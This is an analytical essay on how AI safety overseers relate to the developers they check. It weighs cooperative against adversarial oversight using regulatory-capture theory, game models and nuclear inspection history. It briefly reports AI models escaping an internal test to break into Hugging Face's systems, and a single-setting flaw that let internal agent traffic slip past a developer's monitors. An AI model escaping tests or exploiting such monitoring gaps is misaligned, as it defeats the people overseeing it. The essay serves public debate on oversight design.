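# Should AI overseers be partners or adversaries of the companies they oversee?

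## What AI overseers do and what the disagreement is about

An AI overseer is any person or body whose job is to check whether a company develops AI models safely. Some overseers work for governments, some for outside research groups or audit firms, and some for the developers themselves. In autumn 2026 a public disagreement began over how close overseers should be to the companies they check. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to his company. He cited as a precedent the government supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support within hours, Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are there only because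 the government requires it, and that this sort of monitoring does not work without that requirement and the fines behind it. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, the research non-profit Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

### Who the overseers are

Government testers are public employees. The best known work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, and much of their work is pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its public release. In the United States, government testers have no right to see what they ask for. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, described the federal process as voluntary. The think tank IAPS wrote in *Evaluation Awareness* that CAISI, like private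 evaluators, lacks enough time and model access for rigorous tests. CAISI also cannot block a release.

Outside evaluators work for private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and get their access through a contract with the developer. Until recently, that access nearly always meant querying a model over the internet, often with little time or background information, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) described in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They also noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works within the developer, with access close to an employee's. Neither kind of evaluator can stop the developer from doing anything, but both can publish what the contract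 allows, and both can quit.

A paid auditor is a firm that a company hires to check its conduct against a written standard. Such auditors have long checked company accounts but are still new in AI. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. An auditor cannot halt a model, but it can refuse to sign a clean report. How much that hurts the company depends on whether a regulator, investor or insurer expects one.

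Internal safety teams are on the developer's payroll, and they see more than anyone else because they work with the systems every day. They can stop a launch only if executives have given them that authority, and executives can take it back. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit to work on controlling very capable AI and, as Ough recalled, dissolved it within a year.

The people who can see the most of a developer's systems are also the ones who depend most on that developer. No American overseer has a legal right to halt a model.

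### Cooperative and adversarial oversight

A cooperative overseer relies on trust, shared information and persuasion, and keeps sanctions in reserve. An adversarial overseer assumes the company may hide its faults, so it keeps its distance and relies on independent evidence, publicity or sanctions. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these extremes, and a single arrangement can combine more cooperative methods with more adversarial ones.

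In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out the choices for how oversight can work. The developer can choose when visits happen, or the evaluator can visit unannounced. The public can get no information or a detailed report. An evaluator with an unresolved concern may have nobody to take it to, or may be able to take it as far as the board or a government body. Charnock and colleagues recommend a mixture in which the developer invites the evaluators in, reads the draft report and may redact it narrowly, while the evaluators decide what the report says, publish at least quarterly, and take serious unresolved concerns to the board. Evaluators would be able to take concerns to government later, as the practice matures. The paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. Oversight with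 such a clause is about as cooperative as it can get, and it is hard to see how the public would hear about an assessment that went badly.

One disagreement is whether friendly oversight is better than none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it was when OpenAI signed up its first embedded assessors that November. The programme was voluntary, and he counted it as good news even though it fell short of what Altman had promised. The opposing worry is that a weak check will replace a strong one. Ough suggested that Amodei's plan might last because it could help the companies avoid legislation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Karpf drew a comparison with Arthur Andersen,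 the accounting firm that audited Enron.

The companies' behaviour does not entirely fit the crowding-out story. Amodei called on governments to require the same access at Anthropic's competitors. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to make embedded evaluators compulsory. But this doesn't answer Karpf's complaint that Amodei wants the law to copy practices Anthropic already has, because a company can sincerely want a mandate and also want to write its terms.

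### Four meanings of "independent"

Both sides say they want independent overseers, but they often mean different things by "independent" because the word covers money, personal ties, control over publication and legal power. An overseer can be independent in any one of these respects without being independent in the others.

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers. Others in the field would accept a weaker standard. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that developers neither own nor govern the evaluators, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. These conditions would allow a flat fee, but an evaluator who needs next year's contract would still have a reason to be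 lenient this year. The signatories evidently saw this problem, since they also asked for funding arrangements that would continue after an unflattering report.

Rules about money do not cover personal ties. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. Gyges quoted METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that, by the standards that bind financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself from Anthropic altogether. Gyges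 also gave METR credit for its candour. Neither writer pointed to a finding that had been changed by such a tie, but auditors' rules on conflicts exist so that nobody has to prove bias in each case.

A company may have the power to decide what an overseer's report says (editorial control), or only the weaker power to remove confidential material before publication (redaction). In June 2026, METR opened its summary of a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by warning that the company's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post (METR, 2026). Approval of a whole post is much closer to editorial control than to redaction, even if the team made no changes.

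Legal power means rights that the company cannot withdraw, such as the right to enter, see records, order a repair or impose a fine. It separates compelled access, which the law requires a company to give, from voluntary access, which the company can take away. Being a government body does not guarantee an overseer legal power or control of the work itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of limited control in its account of the part Kenya's AI Safety Institute played in a 2025 international test of AI agents. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The paper found no record of Kenya running a model.

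METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows that an overseer can have some of the four without the others. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, and it stated its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had also secured the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It used that right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers learn what METR believes but cannot check most of its reasons. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. METR had financial independence and its own voice, but it also had staff with friends at AI companies and no legal right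 of access.

Critics fear that this will lead to capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of the company it oversees instead of the public. Money, careers, dependence on the company for information, or a shared outlook can cause capture even if nobody takes a bribe. Karpf focused on careers. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argued that an evaluator with the same skills, working beside the company's employees for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for a job there. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the researcher Meredith Whittaker, focused on access. They argued that people who rely on a company's systems for their research feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose that access, even if nobody censors them.

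### Why AI makes the problem sharper

Inspectors of banks and reactors face all these pressures, but AI overseers face them in a worse form, mainly because the evidence they need is inside the company. Many of the risks now under discussion come from what developers do with their own models before release, when AI agents write code, run experiments and monitor other agents. An outsider who queries the finished model sees none of that. In a trial at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR researcher found that changing a single setting made the company's system mislabel traffic from its internal agents, so that its monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Overseers whom a company invites in may still not see everything they need. Charnock and colleagues noted that the investigators of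 the Hugging Face incident worked on site at OpenAI but could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

An evaluator's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A nuclear inspector can spend years getting to know a reactor whose basic design will not change, but a developer's internal systems "evolve continuously", in the words of Charnock and colleagues, as staff retrain models, connect them to new tools and give them new permissions. A copy built for outsiders to test can be obsolete before they finish. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were also changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. This rapid change is the best practical argument for embedding evaluators permanently, but doing so makes capture more likely, because evaluators who stay long enough to understand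 the systems also get to know the people who work there.

Qualified people are also scarce. Most experts in the safety of the most advanced models work at the companies that build them, as an article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act acknowledged. Few organisations are qualified to do embedded work, and the METR trial at Anthropic consisted of one person for three weeks. Staff also move between the two sides. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR, and that companies and safety officials defend such moves on the ground that people from the developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This defence has some merit, since a strict ban on former employees would probably exclude many of the people who can do the job. But developers pay staff partly in shares, so even at an evaluator that accepts nothing from developers, someone who used to work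 for one may keep a financial stake in the company under examination unless the evaluator makes them sell it.

### Three questions for every overseer

Asking whether an overseer is "independent" or "friendly" therefore settles little. Three narrower questions make it possible to compare an AI evaluator with a bank examiner or a nuclear inspector: what the overseer could find out, what it was free to say, and what happened when it said it.

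An overseer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Safety staff may know a great deal about the company but have no right to publish any of it. An evaluator who is free to publish may have seen very little. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new assessors had too narrow a view of the company.

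The question of what happened after an overseer reported its findings gets the least attention, and it may be the hardest for AI overseers to answer well. Outside testers can spot problems but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht. She said the missing tools included channels for reporting failed safety checks to people outside the company and a duty on the company to fix what the testers find. Publicity can partly make up for their absence. METR's assessment of Anthropic, though redacted in places, raised alarm about AI systems that build their successors, and NPR reported that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation of the practice. METR had no power to order changes, so any effect on Anthropic would have to come through legislators, the public or the company's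 own decision to act.

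## How cooperation wins information and how it can silence the overseer

An overseer that a company trusts will often hear about problems an outsider would miss, but it may also become reluctant to confront the company about them. Social scientists studied this trade-off decades before anyone inspected an AI developer. Much of their evidence comes from factories, mines and nursing homes, where inspectors and managers deal with each other repeatedly.

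### Why a selfish company might cooperate

The case for cooperation does not have to assume that companies mean well. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) modelled inspection as a game in which an agency and a firm each pursue their own interests, basing it partly on two pollution cases in California. In one district, the firm and the agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, for less money. In the other, they fought in court for years, and then the firm installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. Scholz put the cooperative result at roughly 100 tons less pollution a year for $2 million, and the result of the legal fight at 75 tons less for $3 million.

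Either side could do better still by cheating a partner who cooperates. A firm that overstates its reductions might spend only $1 million and remove only 50 tons. An agency might let the firm pay for its own improvements and then demand the scrubber as well, which would remove 125 tons and cost the firm $4 million. These two outcomes are hypothetical, although both sides in the friendlier case worried about them. If the firm and the agency met only once, each would refuse to cooperate for fear of being cheated, and they would end up in court. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

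But firms and agencies usually deal with each other repeatedly, so the agency can use a rule called tit for tat. The agency treats a firm leniently unless the firm evaded the rules last time, and returns to leniency once the firm complies. Against this rule, a firm that always evades saves $1 million in the first year and loses $1 million in every later year. Scholz thought an industrial company with a 20 per cent cost of capital would value next year's dollar at about 80 cents today. At that rate, the later losses add up to $4 million in today's money, which outweighs the $1 million saved, so the firm should comply. With these payoffs, complying is better whenever the firm values next year's dollar at more than 50 cents today.

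The agency must know by the end of each round whether the firm complied. Scholz represented uncertainty as a longer round. If the agency needs two years to find out instead of one, the firm values the next round's dollar at 64 cents instead of 80. If the agency never finds out, the firm has every reason to cheat. AI overseers are probably closer to that extreme than pollution inspectors are, because so much of the evidence is inside the company.

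Another of his results poses a problem for embedding evaluators. One benefit of cooperating is lighter supervision. In one numerical example, a firm would cooperate only if it valued next year's dollar at 67 cents or more. When the agency got better at monitoring cooperative firms but no better at monitoring evasive ones, that minimum rose to 92 cents. An evaluator with employee-like access supervises closely, so a company that invites one in must be gaining something else. A pollution agency can let cooperative firms use cheaper methods, and in the same example a 10 per cent saving lowered the minimum from 67 cents to 23. An AI developer's reward might be public trust or, as Ough suggested, a better chance of avoiding legislation.

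### Sanctions held in reserve

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) starts from a less cynical view of business but recommends much the same policy. It draws on Braithwaite's interviews and observation in pharmaceutical companies, coal mines and nursing homes. Many managers there cared about their reputation and obeying the law as well as money, and the same manager could be conscientious one month and greedy the next. An inspector who starts with punishment insults the conscientious managers and teaches the industry to resist, but the others will take advantage of an inspector who only persuades.

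Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was a pyramid of sanctions. At its wide base the regulator persuades, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic can hardly ever use it. If an agency's only power over a television station is to take it off the air, the agency will put up with a great deal, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with a severe final sanction can be gentler at the base. A study of 96 Australian agencies did find a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, but its data could not measure whether those agencies achieved their goals, so they may have had companies well under control or may have given up.

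Outside evaluators of AI companies have almost no options between complaining and quitting. Quitting is a drastic step, like taking the television station off the air, and the evaluator also loses its own access.

The book's best evidence for friendliness is that it helps inspectors get information. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones learned what they needed to be tough later. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. In nursing homes in the United States and Australia, someone on the staff gave the inspector a useful tip during almost every inspection. But these informants wanted the inspector to insist on the repair, and some hoped to avoid punishment themselves. They would have had much less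 reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone. Safety staff at an AI developer may similarly have concerns they would share with an outsider who could act on them.

### Theories of capture

Economists who distrust cooperation usually start from George Stigler's 1971 essay *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classic model that grew out of it, in which established firms influence a regulator so that its rules keep competitors out. This kind of capture produces too much regulation, at least for newcomers. Later writers added the opposite case, in which the industry gets rules that are too weak or an agency that does not enforce them.

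In 2013, the legal scholar James Kwak described a form of regulatory capture that doesn't require a bribe or the promise of a job. Regulators come to share the industry's outlook because they identify with its people, mix with them socially or look up to them. Conflict-of-interest rules catch little of this, since the regulators sincerely believe what they say. Social ties like those METR has disclosed could have the same effect.

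Partial capture can be enough to silence an overseer. Ayres and Braithwaite modelled capture as the weight that an agency gives to the company's interests alongside the public's. For illustration, suppose the company and the public each value the four possible outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. If the company evades and the agency lets it, the company gets 4 and the public gets 1. If the agency fights back, both get 2. An agency that cares only about the public will fight, because 2 is better than 1. If it gives the company's interests a weight of one third, letting the evasion go is worth 4 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ = 2, the same as fighting. Above one third, it will stay quiet, even if it still cares more about the public than about the company.

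Ayres and Braithwaite saw some benefit in sympathy for a company, because an agency with some regard for a firm's costs is less likely to harass a firm that complies. They hoped that training could teach inspectors to be ashamed both of harassment and of letting cheats off. That may be optimistic, since they also cited a finding from the study of 96 agencies, based on what they called "highly speculative data", that corruption was more likely where an agency combined close cooperation with regular sanctions. Their policy calls for much the same combination. The traditional remedy is to rotate inspectors to another company after a fixed time, but this also breaks up the long relationships on which cooperation depends.

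Capture is easier to allege than to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that observers see it behind almost every regulatory failure. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney expected the commission to grow more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it is only one interested lawyer's prediction. Carpenter and Moss were as critical of economists who infer capture when large firms stop opposing a rule, since inertia or public support for the rule could also explain that.

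Wei and colleagues, drawing partly on Carpenter's work, call something capture only if the outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it through an identifiable channel. To show that an AI evaluator was captured, a critic would have to show that a report was milder than the evidence justified and that a tie or a threat made it so. The critic would need to see evidence for this, which the company may have redacted.

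### Giving a third party the same information

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an arrangement that would help here, called tripartism. The regulator would admit a public interest group as a third party. The group would have access to everything the regulator knows, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue. In their clearest case, workplace safety, an elected union representative walks round with the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report and later letters, and can bring an enforcement action if the inspector fails to. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most Australian states had recently moved in this direction.

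Including interest groups protects against capture partly by making it more expensive. If winning over the agency costs a company L and each group costs another L, silencing the agency and N groups costs (N + 1) × L, and the company wastes all of that money if one group refuses. Companies can capture interest groups too. The book therefore proposes letting other groups compete for the third party's role, so that rivals are always ready to expose a captured group.

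Applying the proposal to AI raises some problems. The details an evaluator sees may help competitors build more capable systems, few interest groups could understand them, and a company that gives access voluntarily may show less if it knows a third party will see it too. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power or information of its own, and they wanted the state to pay for technical advisers. A second evaluator with the right to read the first one's unredacted report, under the same duty of confidence, would provide some of the benefit with less risk.

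### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the answer depends on what an overseer does with its findings. A company earns 3 per period if it complies with its safety commitments and 5 if it evades them unpunished. Once the overseer catches the company evading and acts, trust ends, and the company earns 1 in every later period.

Let f be the chance that the overseer finds the fault, and r the chance that it acts on what it finds. The chance of punishment is then f × r. Let d be the discount factor, so that a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth d today.

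- By evading for one period, the company gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately.
- If the overseer punishes it, the company loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later period. In today's money this comes to 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d / (1 − d).
- The company suffers this loss with probability f × r, so compliance pays when f × r × 2d / (1 − d) is at least 2.
- Solving for f × r, and writing the two 2s as the differences they came from, gives f × r ≥ (1 − d)(5 − 3) / (d(3 − 1)).

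When d = 0.8, the future loss is worth 8 and the immediate gain is worth 2, so compliance is worthwhile if the chance of punishment is at least 0.25.

| Overseer | Finds the fault (f) | Acts on it (r) | f × r | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid partner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Captured partner | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | No |
| Adversary with some access | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | Yes |
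| Adversary shut out | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | No |

The candid partner keeps the company honest even though it doesn't act on more than half of its findings. It could be a little more lenient, but not much. If it finds 80 per cent of faults (f = 0.8), it has to act on more than about 31 per cent of its findings (r = 0.31), and outsiders would struggle to tell an overseer that acts on 40 per cent from one that acts on 25 per cent, which is too few. The adversary's weak point is access. Even if it acts on 90 per cent of its findings, it must find at least 28 per cent of the faults, and a company that controls access can push it below that. The same control gives a partner a reason to be lenient, since every time it acts on a finding it risks losing the access that keeps f high.

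A developer's impatience affects the outcome more than either style of oversight does. At d = 0.5 the threshold is 1, so the overseer would have to find and punish every evasion. A developer may well be that impatient if it thinks its survival depends on the next few months.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the overseer stops trusting a compliant company with probability a in each period, complying is a less reliable way to keep its trust, and at d = 0.8 the threshold rises to 0.25 + 2a. A false-alarm rate of 4 per cent would raise it to 0.33, which none of the four overseers in the table reaches. The permanent loss of trust is also harsher than tit for tat. Scholz discussed such a rule as a "trigger strategy" and pointed out that it gives a blacklisted firm no reason to reform.

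A more important omission is faults the company does not know about, which deterrence cannot prevent. The monitoring flaw that METR's researcher found at Anthropic was apparently one of these. For such faults, f matters a great deal and r rather little, because a company that learns of one will often want to fix it. The case for a friendly overseer is therefore strongest for honest mistakes and weakest for problems that the company knows about and would find expensive to fix.

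### What the nursing home studies found

Some of the most detailed field evidence on how inspectors treat managers comes from Australian nursing homes. John Braithwaite and the sociologist Toni Makkai studied 410 homes around the end of the 1980s, using interviews with the homes' directors and official records of how well each home met government care standards. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), they found that compliance improved after visits in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. They concluded that inspectors should begin with trust and escalate when a home abuses it.

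That association does not come from an experiment. Inspectors showed more distrust towards homes they thought were getting worse, so some of the homes that felt trusted may already have been improving. But the association fits with Makkai and Braithwaite's (1996) observation that qualitative studies of business regulation are full of managers whose commitment to the rules weakened when they felt unfairly treated.

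Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, also asked the same directors how likely inspectors were to detect a violation, how likely a sanction was to follow and how much it would hurt. They found partial support for the idea that homes comply better when their directors expect detection, but none for an effect of the likelihood or severity of sanctions. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, again found partial support for detection, using data from inspections between 1988 and 1990. In the worked example, this is evidence for f. It is weaker evidence against r than it looks, because the range of sanctions for nursing homes was narrow, and a study can hardly measure the effect of penalties that barely vary.

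Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, also looked for capture among the inspectors and found three separate attitudes where most writers had assumed one: identification with the industry, sympathy for firms' problems in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. The other two attitudes were unrelated to an inspector's past job but were associated with hoping for a future job in the industry. A rule against hiring from developers would therefore miss much of the problem, and Karpf's worry about evaluators who will eventually apply to Anthropic looks better founded than worries about those who used to work there. Arguments about the revolving door still tend to ignore such distinctions, as Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) complained in *Leave the Door Open?*.

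An inspector who feels warmly toward an industry may still report every problem. More direct evidence of what overseers do when they find problems comes from an experiment that changed who paid auditors and from data on the leniency of bank examiners.

We can learn little about rare disasters from this evidence. Nursing home inspectors check ordinary standards of care and often find failures. Suppose a catastrophic failure strikes one home in a thousand each year. A researcher who followed 410 homes for two years would have a 44 per cent chance of seeing none, and could not tell which style of inspection prevents them. Trust may also improve the everyday record while nobody looks hard at unlikely events.

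The mines inspectorate in New South Wales had long preferred to advise and persuade, but after a fatal accident politicians pushed it into a much tougher policy based on deterrence. In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) concluded from their fieldwork that the old approach could lead to regulatory capture. They found that the new one could be just as counterproductive, because inspectors and mine operators deal with each other constantly and need some trust to do it well.

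### An early study of capture in AI policy

So far, the evidence on capture in AI is mostly about companies' influence on policy, and less about their influence on the people who test their models. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, mainly about US policy, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were in Europe and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

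Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers pay attention to. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of the information that reaches policymakers in 9. The status that AI companies enjoy, which is one of Kwak's mechanisms, and influence over the media each came up in 7. Most experts feared regulation that was too weak, or none at all, and few worried about Stigler's barriers to competitors.

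These counts show what informed people had noticed, but they do not measure how much any channel changed a policy. The table the interviewees were looking at may also have prompted some of their answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against saying so while the debate was still going on. They also had trouble with the first half of their definition. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when an outcome has gone against the public interest.

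## Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants

An overseer can work inside a company without being invited by it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors and can shut them down, keeps at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, requires the plant's owner to give these resident inspectors a private office and "immediate unfettered access" equal to a regular employee's. Charnock and colleagues cite the rule as a precedent for putting evaluators inside AI companies.

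### How the residents work

The NRC says that on an ordinary day, a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' logs, watches tests and repairs, and checks whether the company has fixed the faults it knows about. Employees can bring safety concerns directly to the resident. The residents' assessments go into public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2025).

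In the program's early years, Congress worried that a single inspector could not know enough about every system in a plant, and that daily contact with the staff might make inspectors less objective. In an early report to Congress, the NRC responded to the first concern by pointing to specialists, who visit from its regional offices to examine matters such as fire protection, radiation and security. They make 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant, according to the NRC's 2012 *Reactor Inspection Basics*. To protect objectivity, the NRC reassigns resident inspectors after seven years at most, much as bank regulators rotate their examiners. It also requires them to disclose any earlier ties to the staff and discourages them from joining in employees' social activities, though they usually live in the same communities as the employees.

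The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974 (Lochbaum, 2014, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*), and the permanent programme started in 1978. Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not yet have a resident on 28 March 1979, when part of its core melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident began at four in the morning, the NRC's first team arrived from an office outside Philadelphia at about ten, and for days officials in Washington relied on confused telephone reports. The agency then extended the programme to every plant because it wanted someone on the spot in an emergency and inspectors who looked at equipment and operators for themselves instead of relying on the company's paperwork.

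Resident inspectors could not fix another problem that came to light after the accident, which was that the NRC had been slow to listen to one of its own inspectors. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months trying to interest his superiors in the danger. He got a meeting with two commissioners six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

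### The shutdown order at Davis-Besse

The NRC had another warning at the Davis-Besse plant in 2001. The plant's reactor sits in a steel vessel under a lid about six inches thick, and 69 nozzles pass through the lid to guide the control rods. If the cooling water leaks, the boric acid in it corrodes the lid's carbon steel. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators of four other reactors found cracked nozzles. At the Oconee station in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle. A nozzle that cracked all the way around could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape.

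In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the twelve reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor. By late November only FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, was still resisting the deadline. It wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on 30 March and offered photographs of the reactor lid from earlier shutdowns to support its case, but NRC staff thought they were too poor to justify an exception. The owners of the six other reactors from the same manufacturer had all inspected their nozzles and found cracks.

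According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, by the NRC's inspector general (2002), the head of the reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut the plant on 16 November, with a memo calling it "unacceptable" to run the plant past 31 December without an inspection. The agency's lawyers raised no objection. The draft reached the commissioners on 21 November. Six days later a senior manager phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked what the company could offer instead.

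FirstEnergy offered that afternoon to shut the reactor down on 16 February, and until then to run it slightly cooler and take some extra precautions. The next day 12 to 16 NRC staff met and voted twice. In the first vote, three wanted to go ahead with the order. The manager in charge then asked a narrower question, whether an ejected nozzle or another serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The NRC dropped the order. Nobody kept minutes or an attendance list, and the agency took another year to write down its reasons.

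When the plant shut down in February, workers found cracks in five nozzles. In March they unexpectedly found that acid had eaten through the full thickness of the steel beside one nozzle, leaving only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the coolant. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, the lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

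The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Reducing unnecessary burdens on owners was one of the NRC's official goals, and the head of the reactor office said he weighed costs only where safety allowed. Richard Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for a unanimous Commission that the finding was wrong. He wrote that the staff had agreed the delay was safe and that the cracks were no worse than they had predicted. He said that judging the staff by corrosion they did not know about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

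Meserve was right about the hindsight. His argument that the staff were unanimous is weaker, because they agreed only after their manager had changed the question. GAO's consultants also found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepts.

The cost to FirstEnergy does not fully explain the decision. Many staff told the inspector general that they would not act without absolute proof of a violation, although the law allowed them to act if they merely lacked reasonable assurance of safety. (Meserve denied that the NRC required absolute proof.) GAO called the demand for proof a "Catch-22", since nobody could prove a leak without shutting down the reactor to look. One senior official cited the burden of litigation, yet FirstEnergy's president had already told the head of the reactor office that he would shut the plant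 voluntarily if the NRC called to say it was necessary. The NRC settled for a compromise even though it had the legal power to act and its lawyers' support.

FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, it paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the agency false information.

### Did the residents fail, or headquarters?

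The NRC's inspection team found that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. An order enforced on 31 December would have uncovered it 47 days sooner. The lid was at its thinnest during those days, which made them dangerous, though the NRC later estimated that it might have lasted another 2 to 13 months. But firmer action by headquarters would have shortened the delay in finding the corrosion by about 3 per cent at most, because most of the delay resulted from failures at the plant and in the regional office.

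The residents had many clues. Unidentified coolant leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, still far below the legal limit of 1. Boric acid clogged the building's air coolers so badly that workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The acid also disabled the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the monitors' filters collected rust. A FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling stop he showed one resident a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The resident told GAO that he did not remember it, that he would not have thought it important, and that he assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting.

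The residents did not know what the rust meant, and they did not pass on everything they saw to specialists who might have known. GAO's account does not suggest that either resident hid anything to protect friends at the plant. The regional office had unfilled posts and was busy with plants it considered worse. It rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which meant fewer inspections and fewer questions. In 2000 the NRC also introduced a new oversight process that kept minor issues out of inspection reports, and the reports stopped mentioning the leak.

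Friendliness may have played some part, since the resident inspectors and the regional office trusted the company to fix the problems it found. But it seems to have mattered more that the inspectors, who had employee-like access to the evidence, didn't know enough to interpret it. An evaluator inside an AI company could easily be in the same position.

### The industry's own inspectors

American utilities also set up their own overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), nine months after Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include engineers and managers on loan from other plants, who know from their own work where people cut corners. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the result to the utility's chief executive and the industry's mutual insurer, which can charge a badly graded plant more. It keeps its evaluations from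 the public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold safety reports that INPO had supplied in confidence.

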